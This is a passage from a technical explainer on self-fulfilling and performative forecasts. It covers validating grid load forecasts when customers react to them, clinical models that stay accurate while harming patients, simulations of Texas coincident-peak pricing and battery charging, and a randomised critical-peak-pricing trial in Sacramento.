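k² × the average squared difference between the old and new published forecasts.

In the example, the loss is 0.25 × (80 − 78)² = 1, which matches the 1 GW miss when the operator publishes 78. The loss is zero if nobody reacts or if the new model publishes the same numbers as the old one, so a small update is safer than a large one.

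Developers in Scotland faced this situation with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see version 3, and might act on it, when analysts developed version 4.

The third error is to compare two models on a history that only one of them influenced. Suppose the existing model's published forecast was 80 GW, a candidate model's forecast for the same days was 77 GW, and the metered load was 78 GW. The candidate misses by 1 GW and the existing model by 2 GW. But if the operator had published 77 GW, the load would have been 79.5 GW and the candidate would have missed by 2.5 GW. Self-fulfilling forecasts instead bias the comparison toward the published forecast. In the earlier transmission line example, a published growth forecast of 9 GW gets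 the line approved and comes true. A rival forecast of 4 GW then looks 5 GW too low, although it would also have come true if planners had published it.

Better modelling does not remove the problem. Liley and colleagues give an example in which each new model would be more accurate than the last if nobody intervened, but performs worse in use. They warn that an organisation might therefore keep an inferior model.

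Two models can also distort each other's data. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) summarises a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions, in which models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days. According to *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings* (OR Manager, 2023), the researchers simulated retraining a model after use, building a new model after another had been in use, and running two models at once. They found that models could impair their own performance and each other's. On a grid, a load forecast that prompts factories to cut their electricity use could similarly make a trader's price model less accurate, even if the trader never reads the load forecast.

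### Two explanations for the same record

A forecaster could avoid these errors by estimating how customers react and allowing for it, but the record may not contain enough information to do so. If the forecast is 80 GW and the load is 78 GW, the no-response load could have been 80 GW with k = 0.5, or 78 GW with customers ignoring the forecast (k = 0). A thousand more days with the same two numbers would not show which explanation is right, because the two differ only for forecasts that the operator has not published. With a forecast of 79 GW, the load would be 78.5 GW under the first explanation and 78 GW under the second.

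Records from varied weather do not reveal what the load would have been without a response to the forecast either, if the forecast always changes with the weather. Suppose the operator forecasts 76 GW at 30 degrees and adds 1 GW for each further degree. The last two columns show the no-response loads, in GW, that would explain the same meter readings.

| Temperature | Published forecast | Metered load | No-response load if k = 0.5 | No-response load if k = 0 |
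|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 32°C | 78 | 77 | 78 | 77 |
| 34°C | 80 | 78 | 80 | 78 |

If k is 0, the no-response load rises by only half a gigawatt per degree. That could happen if many air conditioners were already running at full power, as PJM's staff may have suspected on 2 July 2026. An analyst with this record could not tell whether load rose so little because air conditioners were already at full power or because factories were switching off.

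Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They study what the average outcome would be for given inputs if the forecaster published any number she liked. They show that past data, even in unlimited amounts, cannot determine this average without further assumptions when a fixed formula computes the forecast from inputs the analyst can see. Each set of inputs then appears with only one forecast, so a model that attributes the outcome entirely to the inputs, and not to the forecast, fits as well as the true explanation. They compare the problem to a regression on two perfectly correlated variables.

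Adding the published forecast to the model's inputs can make its predictions worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on 200,000 records that combined real US Census data on people with simulated outcomes. The model relied entirely on the forecast to predict the outcome. When the researchers changed the forecasts, it made larger errors than a model trained without them. A model that learned from the table in the same way would predict that publishing 78 GW on a 34-degree day leads to a load of 77 GW, but if k is 0.5, the load would be 79 GW.

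### What existing logs can reveal

An analyst can recover a forecast's effect from past records if the published number sometimes varies for a reason unrelated to load. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify several conditions that make this possible. Their experiments do not use grid data, so the grid equivalents of these conditions below are inferences.

If chance leads the operator to publish different forecasts under the same conditions, an analyst can compare the loads that follow to estimate the forecast's effect. An operator can randomise deliberately, but ordinary logs also contain some accidental variation, because load depends on the actual temperature while the forecast depends on the predicted temperature. Suppose two days both reach 34 degrees, but the weather service predicted 34 for one and 33 for the other, so the operator published 80 and 79 GW. With k = 0.5 the loads are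 78 and 78.5 GW, and with k = 0 they are both 78 GW. However, people also react to the weather forecast itself, and this comparison would mix that reaction with the effect of the load forecast.

Small amounts of noise were enough in the simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, but a grid has few hot days. Suppose the accidental variation in the published forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 GW, and load varies by 1.5 GW for other reasons. The standard error of the estimated k is then about 3 divided by the square root of the number of hot days. An estimate of 0.5 would be twice its standard error after 144 hot days, or about seven summers with 20 each. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 900 hot days, and customers' habits would change long before then.

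If the operator rounds its published forecasts to whole gigawatts, an internal forecast of 79.49 is published as 79 and one of 79.51 as 80. The no-response load should be almost the same on both days, but with k = 0.5 the metered load is about half a gigawatt lower on the second. The analyst needs a log of the unrounded forecasts to find such pairs of days. Real operators seem to round too finely for this to work well. If New York's operator rounded its forecast of 32,410 MW for 2 July 2026 to the nearest 10 MW, the same reaction would change the load by only 5 MW at each step, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary forecast errors.

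**Alert thresholds.** A threshold can produce a much larger jump. In the earlier example, a forecast of 78 GW or more triggers contracts to cut 3 GW. Days with forecasts of 77.9 and 78.1 GW should otherwise be alike, so an average difference of about 3 GW between their loads would measure the contracts' effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It fails if forecasters lower a 78.1 to 77.9 on days when they think a cut is unnecessary, because the days on either side of the threshold then differ in other ways. If the same threshold also triggers a public appeal, the comparison measures the combined effect of the appeal and the contracts. PJM's dispatch of demand response on 2 July 2026 would be a poor case for this method because generator failures contributed to the decision.

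The result also applies mainly to days near the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that an analyst can extend it to other days if the inputs and the forecast affect the outcome separately. On a grid, customers would have to react as strongly to the forecast at 38 degrees as at 30. This seems doubtful for households, which may be less willing to switch off an air conditioner on the hottest days.

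When an operator replaces its model, the same weather starts to produce a different published forecast, such as 79 GW instead of 80. An analyst can compare similar days before and after the change to estimate how the forecast affects load. Running both models throughout, while publishing only one, shows exactly how far the forecasts differ each day. But anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new tariff or a factory closure, could still affect the comparison. An operator that switched back and forth several times, or changed models in different regions on different dates, would leave a more useful record.

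An unusually complicated forecasting formula can also help. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the outcome depends linearly on an input, but the forecast also includes the square of that input. Any curve in the outcome must then come from people reacting to the forecast. This method suits load poorly because load can curve with temperature for physical reasons, as in the example of the saturated air conditioners.

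All these methods depend on a log of the forecasts that people saw. An operator that revises its forecast several times a day needs to keep every version and its publication time, since a factory may have arranged its shifts around the first one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that benchmark datasets rarely record the deployed model's predictions. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has collected real data on how outcomes change across successive models.

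The proofs also assume that forecasts do not alter the inputs. Grid forecasts can violate this assumption because many load models use recent load as an input. If Monday's forecast leads to a cut in load, that cut lowers an input to Tuesday's forecast, and the analyst has to track the effect from day to day.

### Clinical models that stay accurate while doing harm

Medicine has the best-developed research on this problem. Hospitals use models to predict events such as death or readmission, and doctors choose treatments partly based on those predictions. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that developers build such models with data from patients whose treatment the models did not influence. If doctors then use a model to prevent events in high-risk patients, its predictions may become inaccurate.

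A model can also appear to improve because it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it builds a model of six-month survival and treats only those with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have benefited no longer receive it and die sooner, as the model predicted.

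To see what happens to the model's score, suppose the two groups are equally large and that, when everyone is treated, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without treatment, survival in the second group falls to 20%, which lowers average survival across both groups from 50% to 40%.

A common measure of a model's accuracy is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counted as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

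A hospital might also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that was saving lives because its AUC fell. The AUC falls if doctors give an effective preventive drug to high-risk patients who previously received nothing, because those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight combinations of past treatment, type of outcome and change in AUC. Four are harmful, and the AUC rises in two of these and falls in the other two. Their result covers a simple case in which the hospital previously treated all patients alike and the model distinguishes only two groups.

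In the same simple case, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment cannot have improved decisions. Either no patient's treatment changed, or treatment changed only for patients whose outcomes it did not affect. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would point to the harm that the AUC does not show, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. But a hospital that mistook this gap for an ordinary modelling fault might just retrain the model.

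Retraining can then make the harm worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates this with a model that gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. Doctors reserve ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient does not receive it and dies. When analysts retrain the model on such cases, it learns an even lower survival rate for transplant patients.

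These are proofs, simulations and constructed examples, so they establish that accurate models can do harm but not how often they do.

### From hospitals to grids

The three validation errors apply to grids as much as to hospitals, because they arise whenever someone acts between a forecast and the measured outcome. The calibration result also has a close counterpart. If a forecast of load without any customer response matched metered load before a demand response scheme began, and matches it just as well afterwards under similar conditions, customers have probably not changed the peak. A drop in measured accuracy may be the first sign that the scheme works, although it could equally come from a new factory or a fault in the model.

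An accurate load forecast can also be harmful. The earlier forecast of 81 GW reduced the forecaster's average error by triggering cuts the grid did not need. Accuracy figures do not measure the cost of those cuts, just as the AUC of the radiotherapy model does not measure the patients' shorter lives. Operators therefore need to monitor costs and shortages as well as errors, much as van Amsterdam and colleagues urge hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

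In both hospitals and grids, some people would also have acted without a prediction. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* distinguishes a new treatment introduced with a model from an existing treatment that the model merely promotes. Demand response usually resembles the second case. Some factories would cut their electricity use because of high prices even if nobody published a load forecast, so the forecast causes only the additional cuts.

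Some methods for evaluating clinical forecasts do not suit all grid forecasts. AUC works for yes-or-no events, such as whether a transformer fails or whether tomorrow will bring the month's highest demand, but it does not measure how many megawatts a load forecast missed by. For hospitals, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients with those of other caregivers. A grid company can run such a trial with private alerts to individual customers, but it cannot hide a public forecast from half a region, and the region has only one total load to measure.

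Grid operators know which customers they dispatched, but they have no list of the people who cut back unasked, whereas doctors normally record who received a treatment. Operators do get a new measurement of load every hour, and on mild days, when few people have reason to react, they can observe close to what load would be if nobody responded. They still have to extrapolate from mild days to hot ones, when saturation matters most.

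Liley and colleagues assume that each version of a score is applied to a new group of patients, or that the effects of earlier treatment have worn off. But a grid serves largely the same customers from one summer to the next. A factory that bought a backup generator after last year's warnings can respond more strongly this year, even if the published forecast is the same.

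## Simulations of many users acting on the same forecast

Past records cannot show how customers would have reacted to a forecast that the operator never published. In a simulation, a researcher sets how customers respond and what the load would be if they ignored the forecast, so she can run the same hot day again with a different forecast. The results are reliable only if the behaviour she assumes is realistic.

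Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets*, simulated large electricity users in Texas who try to avoid the coincident peak, the interval when load on the whole system is highest. Texas uses these peaks to divide the cost of its transmission network, so users want to know in advance when they will occur. But the users' own reactions help to decide this. In the model, each user pays

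charge = C × x / S,

where C is the total transmission cost, x is the user's load in the peak interval and S is the whole system's load in that interval. For 2023, C was about $5.72 billion. A user that drew 1,000 MW at a peak of 85,000 MW would pay about $67 million, and a user that had switched off would pay nothing.

### Replaying the 2023 Texas peak day

Load reached 85,464 MW on 10 August 2023, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview August 2023* (2023). Zhang and colleagues took the load recorded on the year's peak day and assumed that 5,000 MW of it, at every hour, belonged to large flexible users such as Bitcoin miners. These users could switch off completely, but each had to consume the same energy over the day as before and stay below a maximum load. The main runs had five users averaging 1,000 MW each. Every 15 minutes, they replanned the rest of the day to minimise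 their transmission charge and energy bill.

To plan, each user has to predict what the others will do. Under "best-response dynamics", users assume that the others will keep to their latest plans. Under "fictitious play", they expect the others to behave as they have on average so far. Fictitious play cut the peak by 5.53% on average across the runs, or about 4,700 MW. Best-response dynamics cut it by 2.15%, and in the worst runs raised it by 1.08%.

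A peak can rise because users shift load to the same time. If all five users expect the peak at 5 pm, each may shift load to 6:30 pm, assuming the others won't, and they create a new peak at 6:30. They can change their plans in the next round, but they can't move load after the interval has passed. If users average over past rounds, one crowded round has only a small effect on what they expect, so they change their plans more gradually. This damps the swings, just as retraining on the average of past loads does for a forecaster.

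The results also depend on how far users can exceed their average load, because a user that switches off has to make up the energy at other times. With 20% spare capacity, it needs five hours at maximum load to make up for one hour off, so it can be off for at most four hours a day. The shutdown times in the table are calculated this way, and the changes in the peak are Zhang and colleagues' results.

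| Spare capacity | Longest full shutdown | Users who average | Users who react to the latest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | Cut of 4.91% | Rise of up to 1.08% |
| 50% | 8 hours | Cut of 5.85% | Varies with the number of users; best cut 5.42% |
| 80% | 10 hours 40 minutes | Cut of 5.85% | Cut of about 4.24% |

The best runs cut the peak by 5.85%, or 5,000 MW. That is all the flexible load, so no strategy could have done better. The worst runs raised the peak by 1.08%, or about 920 MW. Users with 20% spare capacity can add at most 1,000 MW in total to any interval, so nearly all of them must have been running at maximum load in the interval that became the peak.

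Dividing the same 5,000 MW among two to 15 users made little difference overall. Finer control seemed to help. Users who could either halve their load or switch off in each of the four hours of highest demand cut the peak more than users who could only switch off completely, for one to three hours. But the users with finer control could also stay off for an hour longer, so the finer steps may not explain the whole improvement.

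Zhang and colleagues suggest that grid operators publish a smoothed probability of a peak for each interval, to encourage users to behave more like those who average. They did not simulate publishing this probability.

### Two users who never settle

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two equal users must each use all their electricity in one of two hours, and other customers' load is the same in both hours. If the users choose different hours, the load is flat and neither gains by moving. If both start in the first hour, each would gain by moving alone, but when both move, the peak shifts to the second hour and they have the same reason to move back, so their plans can keep changing.

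In that example, the users could settle in different hours. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no user can gain by changing only its own plan. But Zhang and colleagues point out that there may be no such equilibrium when other customers' load differs between the two hours by less than the users' combined consumption.

The table applies their cost rule to invented numbers. Other customers use 10 GW in hour 1 and 10.5 GW in hour 2. A large user needs 3 GWh and a small user needs 1 GWh, and each must use its full amount in a single hour.

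| Large user's hour | Small user's hour | Load in hour 1 (GW) | Load in hour 2 (GW) | Large user's share of cost | Small user's share of cost | Who gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 10.5 | 21.4% | 7.1% | Small user |
| 1 | 2 | 13 | 11.5 | 23.1% | 0% | Large user |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 14.5 | 20.7% | 6.9% | Small user |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 13.5 | 22.2% | 0% | Large user |

Each move leads to the next row, and the move in the last row leads back to the first. The large user creates the peak wherever it goes but pays a smaller share when the small user is there too, while the small user pays nothing if it can avoid the large user.

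An equilibrium does exist if users choose their hours at random with the right probabilities, as game theory guarantees for any game with a finite number of players and options. But no one knows an efficient way to compute those probabilities for large games of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that real users know enough about each other to try to compute them.

If the gap between the two hours were more than 4 GW, the users could not move the peak, and both would avoid hour 2. Zhang and colleagues expect grids to shift from this stable situation towards the unstable one as flexible loads grow.

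### Secondary peaks and rival forecasts

Many users rely on a firm or grid operator to warn them of likely peaks, instead of trying to predict each other's plans. Zhang and colleagues modelled a provider that ranks the eight intervals most likely to be the day's peak. Users switch off in the top two and halve their load in the third and in three chosen at random from the other five. They shift the energy to the cheapest intervals.

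The "naive" provider ranks intervals by the original load. The response-aware provider calculates what the load would be if everyone followed the naive ranking, then ranks intervals by that load. Following the naive ranking lowered the original peak but left secondary peaks close to the intervals it had identified.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose 5 GW of load is flexible, each provider names only two hours, and users move their consumption from those hours to the night. All loads are in GW.

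| Hour | Original load | All follow naive ranking | All follow response-aware ranking | 54% naive, 46% response-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pm | 84.6 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 82.3 |
| 5 pm | 85.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| 6 pm | 84.8 | 79.8 | 84.8 | 82.1 |
| 7 pm | 84.4 | 84.4 | 79.4 | 82.1 |
| **Peak** | **85.0** | **84.6** | **85.0** | **82.3** |

The naive provider names 5 pm and 6 pm. If everyone follows it, the peak moves to 4 pm and is only 0.4 GW lower. The response-aware provider therefore names 4 pm and 7 pm, but this is good advice only if the other users follow the naive ranking. If everyone follows the response-aware provider, the original peak returns, because its ranking accounts for only one round of reactions and is not a fixed point.

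Zhang and colleagues simulated users who spread their cuts over six intervals, so the outcomes need not be as extreme. They report that signals that accounted for users' responses worked better than naive ones, and that results were best when some users followed one provider and some another, because the two groups cut their load at different times.

Users in the simulation could not change provider, but in the simplified case they would have a reason to whenever the mixture was not the best one. If fewer than 54% follow the naive ranking, the peak is at 5 pm, when the naive provider's followers are off and pay nothing, so other users should want to join them. If more than 54% follow it, the peak is at 4 pm and the naive provider's followers should want to leave. Gradual switching would lead to the best mixture, but if everyone switched at once, the peak would return to 84.6 or 85 GW.

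### How much response the Texas record already contains

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 load record includes some response to past peak warnings, but assume it is minor. Other evidence suggests it was substantial. According to a report cited in *Gaming on Coincident Peak Shaving* (Chen, Sethuraman and Xu, 2025), the Texas peak charges reduced load by 3,500 MW during peaks. ESIG, a non-profit association of power-system engineers, reports that crypto-mining load in Texas fell from 1,800 MW to 400 MW by 4:30 pm on 20 June 2023. That was not the peak day, and ESIG attributes the fall to demand response incentives in general, but it shows that the kind of user in the simulation was already switching off that summer.

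If 3,500 of the 5,000 flexible megawatts were already off at the recorded peak, users could have removed only another 1,500 MW, or about 1.8% of the load, rather than Zhang and colleagues' 5.85%. The 1.8% is probably too low, because some of the 3,500 MW may have come from customers outside the simulated group. The 5.85% is more accurate as an estimate of the flexible users' total effect, since adding 3,500 MW back to the recorded peak gives a load of about 89,000 MW without any response, and 5,000 MW is 5.6% of that.

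The assumption may also make the simulation exaggerate how easily users can move the peak to another interval. Zhang and colleagues estimate other customers' load by subtracting 5,000 MW from the recorded load at every hour. If flexible users had already cut some of their use at the peak, this subtracts too much there and makes the remaining load too flat.

The 3,500 MW reduction is an estimate. Dowling and Zhang (2020) note in *Mitigation of Coincident Peak Charges via Approximate Dynamic Programming* that earlier work that estimated a 4% reduction in the peak had no data on load without the charges.

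### When shifting demand is costly

Zhang and colleagues leave out the cost of shifting demand, such as lost production, arguing that the transmission charge is far higher than ordinary energy prices. Chen and colleagues include it and find more stable behaviour. In their main model, two users divide their demand between two periods. Each pays a fixed price per megawatt used in whichever period becomes the peak, and shifting costs rise with the square of the amount shifted. Chen and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium and that users who adjust their plans gradually will reach it.

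They also compare the game with a central controller who minimises the two users' total costs. The peak is the same in both cases, but the users can spend more to achieve it in the game. Suppose, for example, that each user draws 6 MW in the peak period and 2 MW in the other period. Shifting x megawatts costs one user x² thousand dollars and the other 3x² thousand dollars, and the peak charge is $12,000 per megawatt.

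In equilibrium each user shifts 2 MW, so the load is 8 MW in both periods and shifting costs $16,000 in total. A controller would get the same 8 MW peak for $12,000 by having the user with cheaper shifting move 3 MW and the other move 1 MW. The user with cheaper shifting would not agree to this, because it would then draw 5 MW in the period that used to be off-peak and could pay the charge on all of it. If it draws 4 MW in both periods, it pays the charge on only 4 MW whichever one becomes the peak.

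The extra cost disappears if the users together cannot shift enough load to move the peak. Otherwise, it grows as users become more flexible or as the difference between their shifting costs widens.

The two studies disagree about stability partly because their users adjust differently. Users in Chen and colleagues' model move in small steps towards a lower bill, while those in Zhang and colleagues' model can rearrange their electricity use for the rest of the day at every round. Zhang and colleagues' assumption may suit Bitcoin miners and batteries better, because they can change their load very quickly. A factory that has to reschedule shifts is closer to Chen and colleagues' model.

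### Instability under real-time pricing

Forecasts can also affect demand through the retail price. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market in which retail customers pay the wholesale price as it changes. The operator predicts demand for the next few minutes and sets the price at the cost of generating one more unit at that level. Customers adjust their consumption in response, and the operator uses that consumption to make its next prediction. In the simplest version, the operator predicts that demand will stay the same.

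Whether this loop settles depends on the ratio of two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which customers change their consumption when the price changes by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the same measure for generators' output. Roozbehani and colleagues divide the size of the demand elasticity by the supply elasticity and take the largest value over all possible prices as the stability ratio. The market is stable if this ratio is below one.

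Suppose that when the price rises by 1%, customers cut their consumption by 0.5% and generators offer 1% more. The ratio of the two responses is 0.5, so each price swing is half the size of the one before. If the price starts 1% too high, consumption is 0.5% too low, so the next price is 0.5% too low and the one after that is 0.25% too high.

When power stations are running near full capacity, a 1% higher price might bring only 0.25% more supply. The ratio is then 2, so the same customers' reactions double the swings each time.

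A market can be stable even when the ratio is above one. In one of Roozbehani and colleagues' examples, the ratio is 2, but the market is stable as long as enough of the demand does not respond to price. They prove this with a modified definition of elasticity, under which the ratio falls below one.

A stable market can still be volatile. The theoretical limit on average volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. In the simulations, no forecast based on several past intervals stabilised a market from every starting point once the ratio was above about 1.05, although such forecasts could work at ratios up to about 3 if the market started close to balance.

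Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day of prices that changed every five minutes. When the price-insensitive part of demand was reduced to 70% of its original level, real-time pricing made the market 2.33 times as volatile. At 7.5%, the market was 51 times as volatile and practically unstable. These two runs also differed in generating costs and customers' preferences, but in a separate set of runs with costs held constant, volatility still rose as more of the demand responded to price. The model ignores limits on power lines and generators and assumes that every responsive customer reacts to every price.

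### Batteries and cars that follow one price

Household devices can react automatically to a shared price. In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth (2026) simulated 100 German households on one local transformer, using 2025 data. Half had a battery that responded to the hourly wholesale price.

When Hirth kept prices fixed regardless of charging, the batteries charged together in the cheapest hours, and the local peak was 83% higher than without batteries. When he let charging raise the wholesale price, the batteries spread their charging over more hours, and the local peak was 6% lower than without batteries. In all 18 earlier simulations of home batteries that he reviewed, charging had no effect on prices.

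Hirth's model directly calculates the fixed point, where prices cause exactly the charging on which they are based. In practice, wholesale markets set these prices the day before, so electricity retailers have to forecast how the batteries will react. A retailer that ignores the batteries buys too little power for the cheap hours and has to pay for the shortfall, which gives retailers a reason to forecast well. Traders could also profit from correcting retailers' mistakes. But *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026), a companion study of electric cars, says that retailers do not seem to anticipate the reaction, based on anecdotal evidence.

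Even with good forecasts, identical batteries may keep switching their charging back and forth between hours. At the fixed point, several hours have the same price, so a battery has no reason to prefer one of them. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery charges then. Once retailers anticipate this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries can all move to another.

National prices also cannot prevent a new peak where batteries are unusually common. Hirth derives a formula for the highest charging load of a neighbourhood's batteries on a night when they charge from the grid:

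local charging peak = σ × √(r × E).

Here E is the energy that all flexible devices in the country take in that night, and σ is the neighbourhood's share of it. National load minus wind and solar generation falls to a minimum during the night and then rises again, and r is how steeply it falls and rises, in gigawatts per hour. Charging fills this V-shaped valley up to a level line, and the square root comes from the area of the triangle it fills.

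With E at 76 GWh and r at 3.9 GW per hour, national charging peaks at about 17 GW. A neighbourhood with one part in 190,000 of the batteries contributes 91 kW of that. Its other load brings the total to 159 kW, below its old peak of 169 kW. If only half as many neighbourhoods had batteries, at the same density, the national number of batteries would halve and each neighbourhood's share would double. Local charging would then rise by a factor of √2, bringing the neighbourhood's load to nearly 200 kW, above its old peak.

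The difference between fixed and responsive prices is larger for cars. In Hirth's companion study, when half of the households charge a car according to price, the local peak rises by 260% with fixed prices and 5% with responsive ones, after allowing for the extra electricity that cars use. Of the 38 earlier simulations he reviewed, 34 kept prices fixed.

However, five of the six studies that used field experiments or meter data also found new local peaks. Four of them did so under time-of-use tariffs, where the supplier sets the cheap hours in advance, so charging could not change the price that day. These four studies are weak evidence against Hirth's argument about wholesale prices, but they show that real drivers or their chargers do charge at the same time when a tariff gives them the same cheap hours.

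Forecasts of carbon emissions can have the same weakness as fixed prices. Google shifts data-centre work towards hours when the grid's average emissions per unit of electricity are low, according to *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026). This signal suits carbon accounting, but it does not reflect the grid's physical limits or how the grid will respond to large changes in load. If many data centres shifted work to the same low-emission hour, a gas plant might have to start up to supply them.

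### Assumed behaviour and real users

The same 5,000 MW of flexible load on the same Texas day led to anything from a 5.85% cut in the peak to a 1.08% rise, depending largely on Zhang and colleagues' assumptions about how users learn and how much spare capacity users have. A single run in which the peak rises refutes the idea that peak charges always lower the peak. But the percentages don't estimate what Texas users will do, because no one fitted the learning rules to their behaviour. None of these simulations tests a machine-learning forecast either. They use simple formulas for the providers' rankings and the operator's demand predictions, but the same bunching could occur with any forecast that enough people follow.

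The thresholds are more useful because they show what a grid operator should measure. In the two-user game, that is the gap between the highest hours relative to the amount of load that can move. Under real-time pricing, it is how strongly customers respond to price compared with how strongly generators do. For home batteries, it is how unevenly the batteries are spread across neighbourhoods.

Real users also differ in whether they need to consider what others will do. Dowling and Zhang report that 40% of the Texas customers who pay these charges use less than 10 MW, while the typical error in the load forecast is 200 to 500 MW. One such customer can ignore its own effect on the peak, but the combined effect of hundreds following the same alert is too large to ignore. Dowling and Zhang model large users' attempts to avoid the peak as a game that players learn by repetition, with no guarantee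 that their strategies will settle. An operator with frequent meter readings could check whether large users change their plans gradually or all at once after each new warning, and replace the assumed learning rule with an observed one.

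## Randomised experiments that measure the effect of a forecast

Meters cannot record the no-response load of customers who receive a warning, but an experimenter can estimate it by choosing at random which customers to warn. If both groups are large enough, they would have used nearly the same amount of electricity on average had nobody been warned. The average load of the unwarned customers, the control group, is therefore an estimate of the warned customers' average no-response load on the same day and in the same weather.

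Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen households receive an alert and use an average of 2.6 kW during a hot afternoon, while 1,000 others use an average of 3 kW. The alert's estimated effect is a cut of 0.4 kW per household. If household loads have a standard deviation of 2 kW, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.09 kW, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The total cut is 0.4 MW, which is too small to detect in a system load of 80 GW.

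The comparison estimates the group's average response, not the response of any one household. It also misses reactions that both groups share. If the control households hear about the heat on the news and turn down their air conditioning, the experiment measures only the additional effect of the alert. A small trial does not shift the system peak, so it cannot show whether thousands of customers would move the peak to another hour, as they did in some of the simulations.

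### The Sacramento trial

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public utility in California, tested critical peak pricing in the summers of 2012 and 2013. Under this tariff, customers pay a very high price for a few hours on a few days a year, and the utility warns them at least a day ahead. The utility randomly assigned about 174,000 eligible households to ten groups (Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues, 2020, *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*). It invited some groups to join a new tariff and enrolled others automatically but let them leave. A control group stayed on the standard tariff and heard nothing about the programme.

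On event days, households on critical peak pricing paid 75 cents per kilowatt-hour from 4 to 7 pm. At other times they paid about 8.5 or 16.7 cents, depending on how much they had used that month. The utility called about a dozen events each summer, when it expected very high wholesale prices or a system emergency.

About 20% of the invited households (1,568) joined, and 96% of those enrolled automatically were still on the tariff when it began. People who accept an invitation may be unusually keen to save, so comparing only them with the control group would be misleading. Analysts instead compare everyone who was invited with the whole control group, then divide the difference by the share who joined. If the invited households use 0.13 kW less on average and a fifth of them joined, the joiners saved an average of 0.65 kW.

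This calculation assumes that the invitation did not change the habits of people who declined it. To check this, Fowlie and colleagues looked at households that the utility had encouraged to enrol but kept off the tariff during the study. Their main findings held even under conservative assumptions about the effect of encouragement alone.

Todd, Cappers and colleagues (2019), in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, used 23 of the events to test an ordinary baseline, which estimates each customer's no-response load from that customer's own history. They chose the "4-in-5" method, which had performed best among common baselines in earlier comparisons. For each household, an analyst takes the five most recent weekdays without an event, keeps the four with the highest use and averages the household's load from 4 to 7 pm on those days. To allow for hotter weather, the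 analyst then adjusts this average by the change in the household's use before 4 pm:

baseline = usual peak use + (pre-peak use on the event day − usual pre-peak use).

The estimated saving is the baseline minus the metered load. The table gives average results over the 23 events, in kilowatts per enrolled household. Its third row shows an alternative baseline that uses only data from before the programme.

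| | Enrolled automatically | Joined by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised estimate of the saving | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 4-in-5 baseline | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Baseline from before the programme | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Events where 4-in-5 was too low | 21 of 23 | 22 of 23 |

On average per event, the 4-in-5 method found only 39% of the saving measured by randomisation for households enrolled automatically, and 46% for those who joined by choice. At one event, it showed automatically enrolled households using slightly more electricity when they had actually saved about 0.42 kW each. The randomised estimates for these households also have errors, typically about 0.06 kW per event, so chance could explain part of the gap at any one event, but it could not plausibly explain an underestimate at 21 out of 23 events.

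The trial also showed that people can respond to a tariff they never chose. Households that would not have joined if invited, but did not leave when enrolled, made up more than 70% of the sample. According to Fowlie and colleagues, they cut their peak use by about half as much as the active joiners did. Automatic enrolment therefore reduced peak use less per enrolled household but more in total. The reduction was roughly 0.33 kW per household that received an offer, compared with 0.13 kW for invitations.

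### Savings that spill into other hours

The 4-in-5 baseline is too low if households also save electricity on the days that analysts use for comparison. Todd and colleagues call this spillover. They measured it by comparing enrolled households with the control group during each of the three baseline periods.

In the first event, automatically enrolled households saved 0.363 kW, but the baseline method estimated only 0.048 kW, a shortfall of 0.315 kW. On the comparison days, these households had used 0.146 kW less than the control group at peak hours, which lowered the baseline by that amount. They also used 0.034 kW less before the peak on the event day, which lowered it further. Their use before the peak on the comparison days was 0.072 kW less, which raised it. Together, these differences lowered the baseline by 0.108 kW, about a third of the shortfall.

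Across all events, average spillover equalled 58% of the average bias for households enrolled automatically and 81% for those who joined by choice. Savings on comparison days were statistically significant during peak hours but not before the peak. Todd and colleagues do not identify the causes of the remaining bias, though weather differences may be one.

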